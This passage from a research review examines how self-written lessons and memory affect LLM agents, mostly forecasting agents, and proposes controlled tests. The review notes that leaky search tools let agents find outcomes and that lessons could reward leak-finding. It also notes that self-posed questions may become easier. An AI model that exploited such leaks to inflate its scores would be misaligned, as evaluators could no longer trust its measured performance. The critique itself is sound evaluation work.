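WikiTrace with sources scored highest on every suite, and every other memory scored below the agent without memory on at least one suite. Most of WikiTrace's 10.7-point advantage over no memory came from the lessons, and the sources added 3.2 points. The comparison is a little unfair to ExpeL, which saw only one attempt at each task and so could not compare failures with successes as it normally does.

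Lee and colleagues counted gains and losses from memory against the agent's usual result on each task, which was the majority result of three attempts without memory. Of the 821 test tasks, the agent usually solved 649 and failed 172. In an average trial, the agent with ExpeL solved about 62 of its usual failures but failed about 64 of its usual successes. With WikiTrace's lessons alone, it solved 98 usual failures and failed 39 usual successes. With the sources as well, it solved 113 and failed 26.

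### Why some losses are only chance

Some of these losses would happen without the lessons, because an agent's results vary from run to run. Suppose an agent has an 80% chance of solving a task on each attempt. It will solve the task in at least two of three attempts about 90% of the time, so the task will probably count as a usual success. Yet the agent will fail a fifth of its later attempts on average, even with an empty memory.

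Lee and colleagues measured this variation by running the agent without memory three more times. Averaged over the eight suites, the reruns failed 9.7% of the tasks the agent usually completed. The three established memories had similar or higher regression rates. WikiTrace's rate was 6.5% with lessons alone and 4.5% with sources added, so on balance its lessons made the agent more reliable even on tasks it could already do. WikiTrace's gain rate was 35 points above the reruns' rate, compared with 27 points for its lessons alone and 7 to 14 for the established memories.

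The rerun baseline measures net harm. A memory that causes as many failures as it prevents will have the same regression rate as no memory, so finding the harmful lessons requires looking at individual failures.

### How a lesson causes a failure

Across all the memory systems, Lee and colleagues collected 355 runs in which the agent failed a task it had solved in all three attempts without memory. They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to compare each failed run with a successful one and find where the two diverged.

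| Cause | Failures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The lesson was false | 70 | A rule misstated what completes a household task |
| The lesson was sound but did not cover the task | 41 | A rule about answering requests for information led the agent to send an unwanted text message |
| The agent misread a sound lesson | 45 | A rule said an order's items can be changed only once, and the agent inferred that the address can be changed repeatedly |
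| The agent overlooked a better lesson | 28 | The agent ignored a rule to read every page of a list and missed one of the user's friends |
| No link to any lesson | 171 | The agent topped up a payment account, which neither the user nor any lesson had suggested |

The judge traced 184 failures, or 52%, to something in memory. This is a rough estimate because the judge relied on the agent's written reasoning, which may not reflect what caused the agent's actions, and because an agent that cites a bad lesson might have failed anyway.

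The false household rule came from ExpeL. The rule was that a task to examine an object under a lamp ends once the lamp is on and the object is nearby, whether on the desk or in the agent's hand. In fact, the agent has to hold the object. When the agent had to look at a vase under a desk lamp, it switched on the lamp beside the vase, declared the task done and failed. The rule also contradicted one of the runs it was drawn from, in which the lamp was on with a pencil beside it from the fourth turn, but the task ended only at the eighth, when the agent picked up the pencil.

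On PlanCraft and ScienceWorld, WikiTrace did better with lessons from failed attempts alone than with lessons from successful ones alone, and best with both. But lessons from failures alone also produced the highest regression rates when the agent could not consult the sources, 9.3% on PlanCraft and 9.4% on ScienceWorld. When it could consult them, the rates fell to 7.1% and 8.9%.

### False diagnoses in Reflexion's logs

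A Reflexion agent rereads its own diagnosis each time it retries a task, so a wrong diagnosis can lead it to repeat the same mistake many times. *Honest Lying* (Dixit, Kamal and Oates, 2026) looked for such cases in published logs of GPT-3.5 Turbo playing ALFWorld. In 50 games, the agent failed at least once and wrote a reflection. In 16 of these, at least half of its reflections after the first were near-copies of earlier ones. Those games took an average of 7.6 trials, compared with 1.5 for games with more varied reflections.

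None of the 121 reflections from the 16 games named the object the task was about. In one game, the agent had to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine. All 14 of its reflections were about a tomato and a microwave, even though the game had restated the correct task before every trial.

Repetitive reflections might result from a hard task rather than cause the delay. To check, Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 games and wiped the memory before each trial. On the first trial, the agent solved two games that had taken it seven and eight trials with memory. It failed to solve the other 14 within ten trials, so the researchers classed them as too hard for it. On this evidence, false reflections caused the delay in only two games.

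Even this result is uncertain and needs replication. The paper's summary counts none of the other 14 games as solved, but the paper also lists between 2 and 14 trials to solution for them in the original logs, which is difficult to reconcile with the claim that they were too hard. One would also expect a score of zero out of 121 if the reflections had been paired with the wrong games.

GPT-3.5 Turbo is also a very old model. When Dixit and colleagues ran the same 16 games with GPT-4o mini, itself from 2024, all 142 reflections named the right object. But GPT-4o mini also solved only two games, and its reflections were still repetitive. It also made new errors. In one game, it wrote its reflections as numbered plans and then entered text from them as commands, which did nothing.

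### How a guess becomes a rule

A pass or fail result doesn't show which step went wrong. A record of 30 steps may contain several questionable decisions, and the model has to choose one to blame. Even leading models often choose the wrong one. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave models the records of failed tasks and asked for the earliest step that caused the failure. Five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, found it in 43 to 52% of short records (9 steps on average) and 25 to 39% of long ones (29 steps on average).

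More specific feedback may make reflections less repetitive. In the Reflexion logs, repetitive reflections appeared in 82% of the persistent failures on WebShop, where the agent received little explanation of its errors. The figure was 17% on the HumanEval programming problems, where tests show which input produced the wrong result. Dixit and colleagues attribute the difference to the feedback, though shopping and programming differ in many other ways.

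Once the guess that "the task ends when the lamp is on" is in memory, nothing marks it as a guess, so the agent reads it in the same form as a rule that a hundred successful runs support. Agents in FutureSim, a forecasting test covered in a later section, also treated their own notes as settled fact.

Agents also copy flawed examples. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (Xiong, Lin and colleagues, 2025), three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o mini, stored whole past attempts and used the most similar ones as examples. The more closely a new task resembled a stored one, the more closely the agent's output resembled the stored output, including its errors. An agent that queried hospital records was right 16.9% of the time with a fixed set of 100 examples, 13.0% when it stored every attempt, and 38.9% when it stored only attempts that matched the correct answer. A driving agent scored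 40.5%, 32.5% and 50.9% in the same conditions.

Deleting a false lesson may not end its effect on the agent. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, point out that a lesson affects later attempts, from which the model draws new lessons. If the agent stops checking a cupboard because of a false lesson, its later records will contain no sign that the cupboard was worth checking. Deleting the lesson therefore removes its effect entirely only if the system hasn't stored anything that the lesson influenced.

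Wang and colleagues therefore had the agent write advice for each task from its stored attempts and discard the advice afterwards. Discarding the advice worked better than storing it for reuse in all four combinations of model and benchmark they tested, by 3.3 to 28 percentage points. This is strong evidence against keeping lessons by default, but it does not prove that errors propagated in the way the researchers describe, because advice written for a particular task may simply fit that task better.

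Repeatedly rewriting a memory can do similar damage. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, had GPT-5.4 build a memory from the correct solutions to 19 visual puzzles. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, its accuracy on the same puzzles fell from 100% to 53% within ten rounds. The starting figure is inflated because the researchers selected puzzles the model had already solved. In a fairer test, with ten repeated runs on 33 puzzles, accuracy was 58.5% without memory, 55.1% after one round of updates and 38.5% after ten.

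Newer models showed a similar pattern when they managed their own memories. GPT-5.5 scored 78% without memory, peaked at 80% and fell to 68% after 400 steps. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 40% to 58%, then fell to 48%, still above its starting score. Part of each fall is probably due to chance, since the peak is the highest of several noisy scores.

### Do agents really follow their lessons?

There is also evidence that agents often ignore written lessons. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) altered the contents of four memory systems and checked whether the agents' results changed. Scrambling or replacing records of past attempts usually lowered performance a lot, but corrupting written lessons or replacing them with irrelevant ones usually made little difference. Larger models were no more sensitive to the lessons' content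 than smaller ones.

One of their tests used ReasoningBank with Gemini 2.5 Flash on WebArena, a combination whose good results are described in the previous section. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate, but replacing their text with meaningless symbols barely lowered it. Some of ReasoningBank's benefit may therefore depend little on the content of its lessons.

This is consistent with the lamp example, because an agent can easily disregard a garbled or irrelevant lesson, but a false rule about its current task looks like good advice. This also means a developer cannot assume a lesson works just because performance rose after the agent started storing lessons. Replacing the lessons with irrelevant text of the same length would be a useful control.

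### Quoting the failed step

The simplest remedy is to make the model quote evidence before it explains a failure. Dixit and colleagues changed Reflexion's prompt so that the model had to copy the exact action that failed and the game's response, then give a cause and a new plan. The agent solved 2 of the 16 games, the same number as without memory. Quoting a real step may prevent some invented diagnoses, but the model still has to choose the right step.

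### Extracting errors by program

Dixit and colleagues instead wrote a program to pick out the errors. It searched each record for actions that the agent kept repeating and actions that got the reply "Nothing happens" from the game. The reflection prompt then listed these errors and restated the task. The agent solved three of the 16 games, and 86% of its reflections named the right object, but that is a weak test because the new prompt already named the object.

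The researchers also tried the new prompt on four programming problems where the agent's reflections had been repetitive. The agent still solved two of the four, but it gained one problem and lost another. It solved the gained problem on its first attempt, before writing any reflection, so the new prompt did not cause that success. On the lost problem, the new prompt seems to have disrupted an approach that had worked.

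These results are too small to show much. Still, the method suits forecasting errors that software can detect without knowing the outcome, such as confused units or probabilities that add up to more than 100%. It cannot detect when a plausible 80% should have been 65%.

### Linking lessons to evidence

WikiTrace provides the best evidence that checking sources helps. With sources available, the number of failures that the judge attributed to false or out-of-scope lessons fell from 26 to 13. On the three game benchmarks, the agent opened a source in 22% of runs on easy tasks and 44% on hard ones, and doing so changed its plan in 43% of those runs. The advantage over lessons alone was largest, at 17.3 points, when an action had failed and the agent searched past attempts for a specific fact.

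Lee and colleagues attribute the improvement to the sources, but the version without sources also lacked the instruction to check. Even in runs where the agent opened no sources, WikiTrace did better than that version, and the agent reported using fewer lessons. The instruction may have made the agent more selective. Giving both versions the same warning about unreliable lessons would separate the two effects.

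Including the sources raised the cost per task by 17%, a modest increase for the benefit. The sources also helped a second model, GLM-5.3-Flash. Its average score on PlanCraft and ScienceWorld was 71.2 without memory, 90.9 with lessons alone, and 92.7 with lessons and sources. The agent had only about 50 past attempts per benchmark, so all its lessons fit in the prompt. A larger memory would also need a reliable way to find the right lesson.

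For a forecasting agent, the source would be the dated record of the forecasts behind a lesson. That record could show whether the lesson "companies file later than expected" rests on one wrong forecast or fifty, which the lesson alone may not show.

### Testing lessons before storing them

*When Should Agents Remember?* (Tang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) takes another approach, treating each proposed lesson as a hypothesis to test before storing it. Each lesson must include when it applies, what the agent should do differently, what effect to expect and how to verify it. The system then runs the agent with and without the lesson on 8 tasks the lesson should help with, 16 chosen to expose overgeneralisation and 16 the agent already solves. It stores the lesson only if the lesson helps on the first group and does almost no harm on the others. If a useful lesson fails in a recognisable group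 of cases, the system can narrow the lesson's conditions and test it once more.

In one run, the system stored 104 of 380 proposed lessons. It rejected 101 that had improved performance on the target tasks, because they failed an average of 22.8% of the tests for overgeneralisation. Without those tests, the share of stored lessons that proved harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Replacing the tests with a language model's judgement of each lesson lowered the success rate on WebArena from 39.8% to 36.7%. A lesson that sounds sensible or worked once should therefore be tested before it is stored.

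Two similar systems apply this rule to "skills", longer sets of instructions for a kind of task. *SkillSpec* (2026) adopts a new version only if it scores higher than the old one on a fixed set of tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) uses a cautious lower estimate of the improvement, which partly guards against small rises that could be luck. It also rejects updates that harm performance on earlier kinds of task.

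Testing a stored lesson takes many more cases in forecasting. A program can usually check whether an agent booked the right flight, so a few dozen tasks may expose a bad lesson. Detecting a ten-point error in forecasts of 80% takes about 140 forecasts, so eight resolved questions would reveal almost nothing about a lesson that changes forecasts by a few points.

### Deleting stale lessons

Whether deleting stored attempts helps an agent depends on how accurately the system judges results. Xiong and colleagues had their agents delete stored attempts that had led to poor results when used as examples. This improved all three agents when the system judged results by the correct answers, but two of the three got worse when a language model did the judging.

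| Agent | Correct answers: no deletion | Correct answers: deletion | Model's judgement: no deletion | Model's judgement: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital records | 38.9% | 42.7% | 31.4% | 32.0% |
| Driving | 50.9% | 51.8% | 37.0% | 34.0% |
| Network attacks | 63.3% | 67.7% | 60.7% | 53.1% |

Resolved questions give forecasters correct answers, but a forecasting system that deletes a lesson after one bad score may be reacting to chance.

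Other results favour deleting whole entries over editing them. In the visual puzzles, Zhang and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 scored 43.2% when it could rewrite old lessons, 50.0% when it could only add new ones, and 64.0% when it could add and delete but not rewrite. It scored 76.6% when it kept the original attempts and no lessons. AutoRefine, a system that prunes and revises its lessons, beat a plain store of lessons in only one of the six settings that Wang and colleagues compared. It also writes and retrieves lessons differently from the plain store, so pruning may not be the cause.

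## Do post-mortems on resolved questions improve AI forecasters?

Lessons from resolved questions have made several AI forecasters more accurate in tests on past events, and in one case they halved the Brier score. However, the simplest kind of post-mortem did little to improve accuracy. Much of the improvement came from the first batch of lessons rather than from continued learning, and some may have come from leaked outcomes.

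### How ForecastCompass turns outcomes into lessons

*ForecastCompass* offers the most detailed experiment. Its agent works in weekly cycles:

1. The agent assigns each new question to a type, such as "winner of a team sports match", and retrieves the lessons for that type.
2. It lists up to five factors that should drive the outcome, searches for evidence on them and gives a probability for each possible outcome. The search excludes anything from the last week before the event resolves.
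3. Once the question resolves, the agent researches it again with later evidence and writes the retrospective account.
4. A language model compares the two accounts with the outcome. It looks for factors the agent missed, evidence that misled it, and too much or too little confidence.
5. The model pools its findings across all the week's questions of the same type and revises the lessons.

The model repeats the last two steps two or three times. The lessons come in two kinds. Factor lessons describe what to look for and how it usually changes the forecast. For a sports match, the factors include the betting market's price, the availability of important players and the effects of travel. Calibration lessons describe how far to move a probability. One is to avoid treating several copies of the same news report as independent evidence, and another is never to forecast exactly 0 or 100%.

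The third step seems to work less well than intended. An agent that finds the outcome should score close to zero, yet forecasts made with later evidence scored between 0.109 and 0.241. In all four settings, the full system beat those forecasts without seeing the later evidence. The researchers blame hindsight bias and overconfidence, but overconfidence in a known outcome would improve the score. More likely, the second search often failed to find the outcome.

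### What ForecastCompass achieved

The researchers used one week of resolved questions to build the first set of lessons, then tested the agent on the next four weeks. The table shows average Brier scores on a scale from 0 to 2, where lower is better.

| Model and benchmark | No memory | Reflexion-style lessons | ForecastCompass, lessons frozen | ForecastCompass, lessons updated weekly | Share of the gain already present with frozen lessons |
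|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, Prophet Arena | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.083 | 0.075 | 89% |
| GPT-5-mini, FutureX | 0.241 | 0.203 | 0.203 | 0.187 | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, Prophet Arena | 0.202 | 0.196 | 0.134 | 0.118 | 81% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, FutureX | 0.266 | 0.252 | 0.243 | 0.216 | 46% |

The Reflexion-style agent comes closest to an ordinary post-mortem. After each question resolved, it read its original reasoning, its probabilities and the outcome, and wrote a reflection on what had gone right or wrong. It then saw the relevant reflections when it forecast later questions. This did not change GPT-5-mini's score on Prophet Arena, but it improved scores by 0.006 to 0.038 elsewhere. The improvement was not statistically significant on either benchmark (p = 0.96 and 0.19).

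Adding the retrospective account to these reflections improved GPT-5-mini's score only slightly, from 0.150 to 0.138 on Prophet Arena and from 0.203 to 0.198 on FutureX. Most of the full system's advantage over simple post-mortems therefore seems to come from pooling lessons by type of question. This is consistent with single outcomes being mostly too noisy to learn from, though the full system also differs from Reflexion in other ways.

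### A better prompt or continued learning?

In the frozen version, the agent kept its first set of lessons without revising them. The last column of the table shows this version's gain over no memory as a share of the full system's gain. With GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena, for example, the frozen lessons improved the score by 0.067 and the updated ones by 0.075, so the first set achieved 89% of the full gain.

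A frozen set of lessons is in effect a better prompt, which raises the agent's accuracy once but doesn't help it learn anything further between week one and week four. Only the rest of the gain, between 0.008 and 0.027, can count as improvement over time.

The shares in the table include week 1, when the frozen and updated lessons were still identical. The researchers also used that week to choose the number of revision rounds. Over weeks 2 to 4 alone, the frozen lessons accounted for 86% and 78% of the gain on Prophet Arena, and 49% and 29% on FutureX. So continued updating seems to matter, at least on FutureX.

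It is less clear whether the benefit of updating the lessons grows over time. Averaged over the four settings, updated lessons beat frozen ones by 0.009 in week 2, 0.025 in week 3 and 0.033 in week 4. But the week 4 figure depends heavily on Gemini's result on FutureX, and without that setting the advantage peaks in week 3. The gap could also widen because the frozen lessons go out of date, even if the updated ones get no better.

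The researchers later ran GPT-5-mini on six more weeks of FutureX, and the full system kept its advantage. Its average score was 0.196 (lower is better), compared with 0.220 with Reflexion-style lessons and 0.227 without memory. Its advantage over no memory was about 0.03, down from 0.054 in the first four weeks. The extension had no frozen version, so it cannot show how much the later lessons contributed.

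### Did the lessons improve calibration?

Expected calibration error (ECE) fell in all four settings. With GPT-5-mini, it fell from 0.114 to 0.077 on Prophet Arena and from 0.263 to 0.195 on FutureX. With Gemini, it fell from 0.106 to 0.090 on Prophet Arena and from about 0.299 to 0.198 on FutureX.

If every question had two outcomes and the calibration gap were the same in every bin, the calibration term of the Brier score on this scale would be twice the square of the ECE. By this rough calculation, the term would fall by only about 0.014 for GPT-5-mini on Prophet Arena, while the Brier score fell by 0.075. Most of that gain probably came from refinement, which a recalibration formula barely changes. On FutureX, the same calculation gives a drop of 0.06, which is more than the total gain of 0.054, so a recalibration formula might have done about as well.

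The researchers also removed each kind of lesson in turn, using GPT-5-mini on FutureX.

| Lessons in the prompt | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.241 | 0.263 |
| Factor lessons only | 0.205 | 0.220 |
| Calibration lessons only | 0.207 | 0.209 |
| Both | 0.187 | 0.195 |

Calibration lessons reduced ECE more than factor lessons did. But each kind alone produced about two-thirds of the Brier gain, so their effects overlap. Perhaps any sensible advice about a type of question gives some of the benefit.

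A developer could have put some of that advice in the original prompt without a post-mortem. For example, Prophet Arena takes its questions from prediction markets, and the sports lessons include using the market's price as a starting point. As with the earlier self-correction experiments, a better first prompt might remove part of the gain. Lessons that Gemini wrote also improved GPT-5-mini's forecasts on FutureX, so they must cover more than Gemini's own habits.

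The results also depended on how many times the model revised its lessons. In week 1 on Prophet Arena, GPT-5-mini scored 0.130 without memory, 0.135 after one round of revision, 0.064 after three and 0.087 after four. On FutureX, the score was 0.221 after two rounds and 0.308 after four, almost the same as without memory. The researchers fixed the number of rounds before the later weeks, so choosing it did not inflate those results. A developer using the method on other questions could still easily choose a bad number.

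Checking the lessons on a few held-out questions did not solve the problem. The version that did best on a sample from week 4 was the worst of three in week 5, because the mix of topics had changed.

### Live-Evo: forecasts with and without lessons

*Live-Evo* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that forecasts every question twice, first with lessons and then without. Before the first forecast, a language model combines up to five relevant lessons into a short guideline for the question. After the question resolves, the software compares the two Brier scores. If the guideline helped, the lessons behind it gain weight and the agent sees them more often. If it hurt, they lose weight, and the model writes a note on how to combine lessons better next time.

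This is a good design because the lessons came from earlier questions and both forecasts are made with the same news. But one pair of forecasts is very noisy evidence, and every lesson behind the guideline gets the same credit or blame.

The researchers tested the system on 500 Prophet Arena questions over ten weeks. With GPT-4.1-mini, the Brier score fell from 0.19 without lessons to about 0.15 with them, an improvement of 20.8%. When they switched off the weights, the score rose to 0.17, so about two-thirds of the gain came from using outcomes to decide which lessons to trust.

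The headline figure is unusually high. On the same benchmark, GPT-4.1 improved by 3.0%, Qwen3-8B by 3.5% and GPT-5-mini by 4.5%. On FutureX, GPT-4o-mini improved by 4.4%, GPT-5.6-luna by 3.3% and GPT-5.4-mini by 1.1%, while GPT-4.1-mini got 1.3% worse. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more room to improve and more failures to learn from. But without lessons, Qwen3-8B scored the same as GPT-4.1-mini, and it gained far less from them. GPT-4.1-mini was the system's default model, so the system's settings may suit it best.

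The benefit also did not clearly grow over time. In the weekly figures, lessons improved GPT-4.1-mini's score on Prophet Arena by an average of about 0.05 in the first five weeks and 0.04 in the last five. The researchers cite the widening gap between the two agents' cumulative betting returns as a sign of continuous improvement, but a constant weekly advantage would also widen that gap.

#### How a new lesson gets into memory

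Live-Evo's test for new lessons is much weaker than its test for old ones. The software takes the worst 30% of forecasts and has the model write a candidate lesson from each. The agent then forecasts *the same question* again with that lesson, and the lesson enters the memory if the Brier score improves enough.

A lesson can pass this test and still be useless on other questions. Advice to trust favourites less, for example, is bound to help on a match that the favourite lost. A lesson can also pass by luck. Suppose an agent's forecasts vary between runs, so that it gives an event a 70% chance half of the time and 90% the other half. If it said 90% and the event did not happen, it scored 0.81. On the second attempt it has an even chance of saying 70% and improving to 0.49, so a lesson that has no effect would pass half of the time. Selecting the worst forecasts makes passing by luck more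 likely, because they include many of the agent's unluckiest runs.

The weights may eventually push bad lessons out of use, but only after those lessons have affected real forecasts. Testing each candidate lesson on other resolved questions would be a better filter, although it would require many more resolved questions.

### ForeDreamer: removing the written lessons

The agent in *ForeDreamer* (2026) learns by editing a bank of written forecasting lessons and, separately, by developing instructions and small programs that condense search results into usable evidence. The researchers switched off each kind of learning in turn.

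| What the system learned | Qwen3.5-Flash, Prophet Arena (Brier) | Qwen3.5-Flash, FutureX (accuracy) | GPT-5.4-Nano, Prophet Arena (Brier) | GPT-5.4-Nano, FutureX (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (raw search results) | 0.206 | 33.0% | 0.208 | 27.7% |
| Written lessons only | 0.166 | 38.9% | 0.210 | 27.7% |
| Evidence processing only | 0.177 | 33.5% | 0.207 | 34.0% |
| Both | 0.147 | 41.1% | 0.184 | 38.8% |

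Adding written lessons to the evidence processing improved Qwen's Brier score from 0.177 to 0.147, and it also improved the scores in the other three columns. But written lessons alone did not improve GPT-5.4-Nano's score. The lessons may help that model only when the evidence has already been processed. The difference could also be partly due to chance.

The way the researchers chose the final system probably inflates these gains. For each Prophet Arena category, the system learned from five questions and used the same five to decide whether to keep each change. The researchers then ran the five best candidates on the test questions and reported the best score.

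On the 188 FutureX test questions, an accuracy of about 41% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. If five systems were equally good and their errors were independent, the best would score about 4 points above their true accuracy by chance. The gain would be somewhat smaller here because the systems answer the same questions, but it is still a large part of the 7.6 points that lessons added for Qwen. If the reduced versions were selected the same way, some of this bias cancels out.

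*ForeDreamer* also split its questions at random instead of by date, so its lessons could include information about outcomes that came after the forecasts they were used for. This leakage probably matters little for most topics because there were only five source questions per category, but a fair test should rule it out.

### EvoForesight: lessons written without the outcome

Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, describe EvoForesight, a system that writes questions from each day's news and forecasts events that resolve the next day. After each forecast, a judge model scores the agent's searches against written criteria. The system also turns useful actions and recurring mistakes into lessons, each written at four levels, from a general principle to a specific procedure. For a new question, the agent uses the most specific level that fits.

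Chen and colleagues withheld the outcome from the judge because a correct forecast does not prove that the reasoning was good. By this report's definition, these are reflections, not post-mortems.

The researchers built three sets of lessons from growing collections of past attempts.

| Past attempts behind the lessons | Brier score | Average error on numerical questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 | 2.80% |
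| 88 | 0.128 | 2.40% |
| 186 | 0.123 | 2.32% |
| 262 | 0.122 | 2.28% |

The agent improved each time, but more than half of the improvement in Brier score came from the first 88 attempts and almost none from the last 76. The last improvement, 0.001, is far too small to distinguish from chance. Chen and colleagues argue that the later lessons cover rarer topics, which their test questions seldom include. That is plausible, and testing the agent on a broader set of questions could check it.

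The Brier score improved by about 10% in total, without any feedback from outcomes. Some of the gain in other systems may therefore also come from rereading the agent's work and writing down good research habits, and might remain if the reviewer never saw the result.

Lessons also changed how the agent searched. On questions written from a template, it made 44% fewer tool calls with no loss of accuracy. On more varied questions, it made 13% more tool calls, and its average numerical error fell from 3.40% to 2.31%. The extra research may explain some of that improvement.

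Chen and colleagues also trained the weights of GLM-4.7-Flash over two rounds as the number of resolved questions grew from 600 to 1,000. Its Brier score fell from 0.651 to 0.636 and then to 0.630, so the gains slowed here too. A version of the whole system, running on GLM-5.1, held first place on the live FutureX leaderboard for three weeks in August and September 2026. Leakage cannot explain this result, but the ranking does not isolate the effect of the lessons.

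### Seven agents on live questions

The company Ability AI has run seven forecasting agents since February 2026, specialising in areas such as energy, biotechnology and financial markets. *A Measurably Self-Improving Multi-Agent Forecasting System* (2026), by Eugene Vyborov and Dmytro Filatov, is the developers' own account of the results. It covers 96,161 predictions, of which 73,552 have resolved. The agents' underlying models stayed the same throughout.

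Vyborov (2026) describes the feedback process in an article about the paper. When a forecast misses by more than 40 percentage points, another agent identifies which assumption about the world was wrong and stores the lesson. One lesson was that the oil producers' group OPEC+ can change output faster than the agent had assumed. All seven agents search these lessons before each new forecast. A separate analyst agent tells each forecaster about patterns in its record, such as being too cautious.

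The developers compared five of the agents before and after this coaching began in March. Three improved on both the Brier score and the "surprise rate". After feedback that it was about 11 points underconfident, the biotechnology agent raised its average confidence by 7.7 points and became more accurate. The markets and semiconductor agents also received advice to be more confident, but became less confident, and their surprise rates rose. Vyborov acknowledges this and calls getting agents to absorb feedback the main unsolved problem.

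The comparison had no concurrent control group, so an apparent improvement might only mean that the news became more predictable or that the agents, which write their own questions, started asking easier ones. The agents also received several kinds of feedback at the same time, so even a real improvement might not have come from the post-mortems.

The surprise rate is a poor measure of learning. If it uses the same 40-point threshold as the lessons, a 55% forecast counts as a surprise whether or not the event happens. An agent can therefore lower its surprise rate by making more extreme forecasts, without learning anything about the world. This may partly explain the overall fall from 48.7% to 44.4%.

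The developers also report that noise accounts for 93.5 to 99.7% of their agents' errors and bias for the rest. They calculated this from predictions grouped by subject and time horizon, so the noise figure probably includes chance as well as inconsistency between runs. The finding still suggests that telling agents to raise or lower every forecast would fix only a small part of the error.

### Could leaked outcomes explain the gains?

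Leakage is the most serious problem in these backtests. A worked example in Live-Evo shows how it can happen. The agent forecasts an American football game between Cincinnati and Pittsburgh on 16 October 2025. Without lessons, it gives Cincinnati, the eventual winner, a 35% chance. With lessons to distrust early betting odds and look for information from close to the game, it raises that to 55%.

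But the summary of the agent's reasoning includes the phrase "close 33-31 victory", and 33-31 was the final score. The log also records that the last search confirmed the game's conclusion. The software added a date limit to each search to exclude later pages, but the limit seems to have failed at least here.

Forecasting each question with and without lessons does not solve this problem, because both agents have the same faulty search tool but only one has a lesson advising it to look for the latest news. If outcomes sometimes leak, that lesson helps the agent find them, so its score improves and the software gives the lesson more weight. Over many weeks, the lessons could make the agent quite good at finding leaks.

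Some lessons in *ForecastCompass* carry a similar risk. Its memory for sports matches includes instructions to check whether a forecast should move towards a recorded result and to trust fresh official records, but also not to use anything from after the cut-off. Since the search should stop a week before the event resolves, a legitimate search should rarely find a recorded result. A lesson about records would be especially useful to an agent whose search tool leaked later information, though this doesn't prove that leakage produced the gains.

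In *AI forecasting in 2026*, Metaculus encourages developers to enter live tournaments instead. Testing agents with a frozen copy of the internet is a partial solution for developers who want faster results. In a test described on Epoch AI's *BTF-3* page, agents research 1,907 resolved questions using only such a copy, so they cannot look up the answers. Developers would still have to process the questions in date order.

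### Other limits of the experiments

Most of the models tested are small or old. The largest gains came from GPT-5-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3.5-Flash. A stronger model may already check the market price and the date of the event, so it would have less to learn from the lessons. But it may also be better at writing and applying them. Live-Evo found small gains with newer models, which is the closest thing to evidence on how much stronger models would benefit.

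The tests also lasted only four weeks, which allowed just three revisions of the lessons before the final week's forecasts. Many questions in a given week depend on the same events, such as a tournament or a central bank's decision, so a few surprises can decide which system wins. The significance tests in *ForecastCompass* treat the questions as independent, so they probably overstate the certainty of the results. On FutureX, the reported 95% interval for the improvement runs from 0.002 to 0.044, which fits a p-value of roughly 0.02 better than the reported p < 0.001. The Prophet Arena result is strong enough that correlation between questions is unlikely to explain it alone.

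Learning and applying lessons also takes extra computation. In *ForecastCompass*, the agent wrote only 7% more text per forecast than an agent without memory, but this figure leaves out the computation used to build the memory. In EvoForesight, drawing lessons from one attempt took about 303,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), or nearly 80 million for all 262 attempts. A fair comparison would let the agent without lessons use the same amount of computation to run more searches or average several forecasts.

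### What a fair test would need

The test should run on live questions, with every version of the agent forecasting at the same time. FutureSearch, a company that builds forecasting agents, points out that a developer who changes a bot's prompt may wait months to learn whether the change helped. By then, the news, the questions and the competing bots have all changed. Running the old and new versions side by side means both face the same conditions, although it doesn't shorten the wait.

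The developer should run several versions of the same model, because comparing only lessons with no lessons cannot show why the lessons helped.

| Version of the agent | What its prompt contains | What it would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| No lessons | The ordinary prompt | The baseline |
| Expert checklist | A page of good general advice, which never changes | Whether lessons beat a well-written prompt |
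| Placebo lessons | Real lessons of the same length from unrelated types of question | Whether the content of the lessons matters |
| Frozen lessons | Only the lessons from the first month | The one-off benefit |
| Updated lessons | All the lessons so far | Whether the agent keeps learning |
| Outcome-blind lessons | Lessons from a reviewer who never saw the results | Whether knowing the outcome helps |

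The placebo is important because replacing an agent's lessons with meaningless symbols sometimes barely changes its results, as an experiment in the previous section showed. A long list of warnings could also make an agent more cautious, which would improve the score of any overconfident model. If placebo lessons work as well as real ones, the developer doesn't need to write post-mortems.

If the agent with updated lessons is improving over time, its lead over the agent with frozen lessons should grow as the months pass. The developer would also need to build a new set of frozen lessons later, using recent questions. If that set worked as well as the lessons from the full history, the agent would need fresh lessons but would gain nothing from accumulating them.

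The test has to be large. Suppose the difference between two versions' Brier scores on the same question has a standard deviation of 0.10, on the usual scale from 0 to 1. To detect an average improvement of 0.01 with 80% power at the 5% significance level, the number of independent questions needed is

n = [(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.10 / 0.01]² = 784

If the questions come in groups of five about related events, and the differences within a group are correlated at 0.2, the number of questions needed rises by a factor of 1 + 4 × 0.2 = 1.8, to about 1,400. Detecting an improvement of 0.03 would take about 160. A test of a few hundred questions can therefore confirm or refute the large gains on Prophet Arena, but not the small ones that Live-Evo found with most models.

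Running each version several times on every question would reduce the noise from inconsistent answers. It would not help with correlated events, so the developer should analyse the results by group of related questions. Before the test begins, the developer should also fix the number of revision rounds and the rules for keeping lessons. The report should give every version's result, with calibration and refinement listed separately alongside the Brier score. It should also include a version of the baseline with a recalibration formula fitted to the same resolved questions that produced the lessons.

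## Does a running log of beliefs help before the outcome is known?

Repeated research takes fewer resources with a running log, and some models also forecast more accurately. The gain varies a lot between models, and in a test of 12 models there was no gain on average. Forecasts improve as a question nears its deadline, but mainly because there is more news to find.

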